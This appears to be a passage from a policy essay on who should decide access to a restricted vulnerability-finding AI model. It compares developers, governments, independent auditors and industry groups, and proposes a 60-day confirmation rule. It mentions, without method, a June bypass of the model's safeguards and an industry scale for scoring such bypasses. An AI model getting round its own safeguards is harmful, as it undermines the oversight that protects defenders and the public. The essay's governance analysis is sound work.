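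One competent national agency could search the software for flaws on behalf of Portugal's hospitals and send them the results, so Portugal doesn't need hundreds of approved organisations for this. ENISA's loss of access therefore matters more than losing one of about 200 organisations in the programme would suggest, because an agency like it can help many others that will never be on the list.

There are legitimate security reasons to be cautious about foreign organisations, but Anthropic already weighs those reasons for each applicant. A ban on all foreign nationals treats an allied hospital regulator the same as a hostile intelligence service.

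Exclusion may also harm the country that imposes it. A European utility that lost Fable on a Friday evening has learned that a foreign government can switch off part of its defences without explanation. It might reasonably switch to GLM-5.3, which nobody can take away. American developers would then lose a customer and the monitoring that helps them notice misuse.

Small organisations have a similar complaint within each country. If technology leaders did delay the executive order with a few phone calls to the president, they had influence that the Shrinkpic volunteers will never have. The volunteers may be content for someone else to run the model, as long as their program gets searched and they get help with the patches. Currently, if nobody searches it, no company or official owes them an explanation.

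### Four possible deciders

The developer, a government, an independent body and an industry group could each decide who gets a dangerous model. They have different weaknesses.

| Decider | Information | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best | Gains sales and publicity from its own choice | Can decide at once | To its owners and trustees, and to the public only through disclosure laws |
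| A government | Can run tests and has secret intelligence about attackers | Uses unpatched flaws for spying, and powerful companies lobby it | Three days in June to stop a model, 18 more to lift the controls | To courts, legislators and voters, if they know its reasons, but not to people abroad |
| An independent body | Sees only what developers or the law let it see | Small, unless developers pay for it or control its access | Slow to set up, potentially quick afterwards | To whoever appoints it, and to the public if it publishes its findings |
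| An industry group | Pools what several companies know | Members compete with the firms they exclude | As fast as its members can agree | Mostly to its own members |

The government's conflict of interest goes beyond spying. The executive order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA's director, who answers to the defence secretary. In March the secretary had moved to remove Anthropic from military work, though the NSA kept working with the company, according to Insurance Journal. The NSA can therefore be classifying a company's models while its parent department is in a dispute with that company. Even if the NSA is fair, it will have trouble proving so because the test is secret.

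In its scaling policy, Anthropic suggests that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. Until governments arrange this, it would accept standards bodies or auditors working under voluntary agreements. The proposal concerns catastrophic risks across the whole industry, but it would suit restricted releases well, because the evidence on exploits is technical and an auditor could check it under a confidentiality agreement. The difficulty, which AISI also had in September, is that an auditor who works by invitation depends on the developer for the material it reviews, even if its opinions are independent.

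An early form of the industry group already exists. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for scoring bypasses of a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposes to score each bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it.

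By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure and fairly low on the second. The first measure is sensible because it measures marginal risk. But Anthropic's own case looked best on that measure, and the company proposed it while the case was still recent, so rivals and customers should help set the weights. Companies in such a group can check one another, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the June bypass despite Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

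Industry is well suited to setting a shared scale but not to choosing who gets the model, because the members of an industry group would be deciding whether to give their own competitors access. Making that choice together would also bring the group much closer to the agreed refusal to supply that Singh's competition-law argument depends on.

The developer and a public authority should share the decision. The developer should make the first choice, because it has the model before anyone else and can widen access later if it was too cautious. That choice should expire after a fixed period, say 60 days, unless the authority confirms it. To confirm it, the authority would need an outside tester's report and would have to publish its reasons, leaving out only details that would help attackers. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to defend the April restriction in early June.

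If the authority misses its deadline and the restriction lapses, a dangerous model could go on general sale without anyone having decided that it should. If the restriction continues instead, the developer keeps its chosen list of users only because the authority was slow. A middle course would open the restricted model to anyone who passes a published check of identity and purpose, which is roughly what Anthropic did voluntarily in October.

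Even then, the authority could stop a release more easily than it could widen one. The June directive showed that the US government can cut off everyone's access to a model in an evening. Forcing a company to serve a customer it has refused is much harder under US law, and would probably require a new statute giving rejected defenders a right of appeal.
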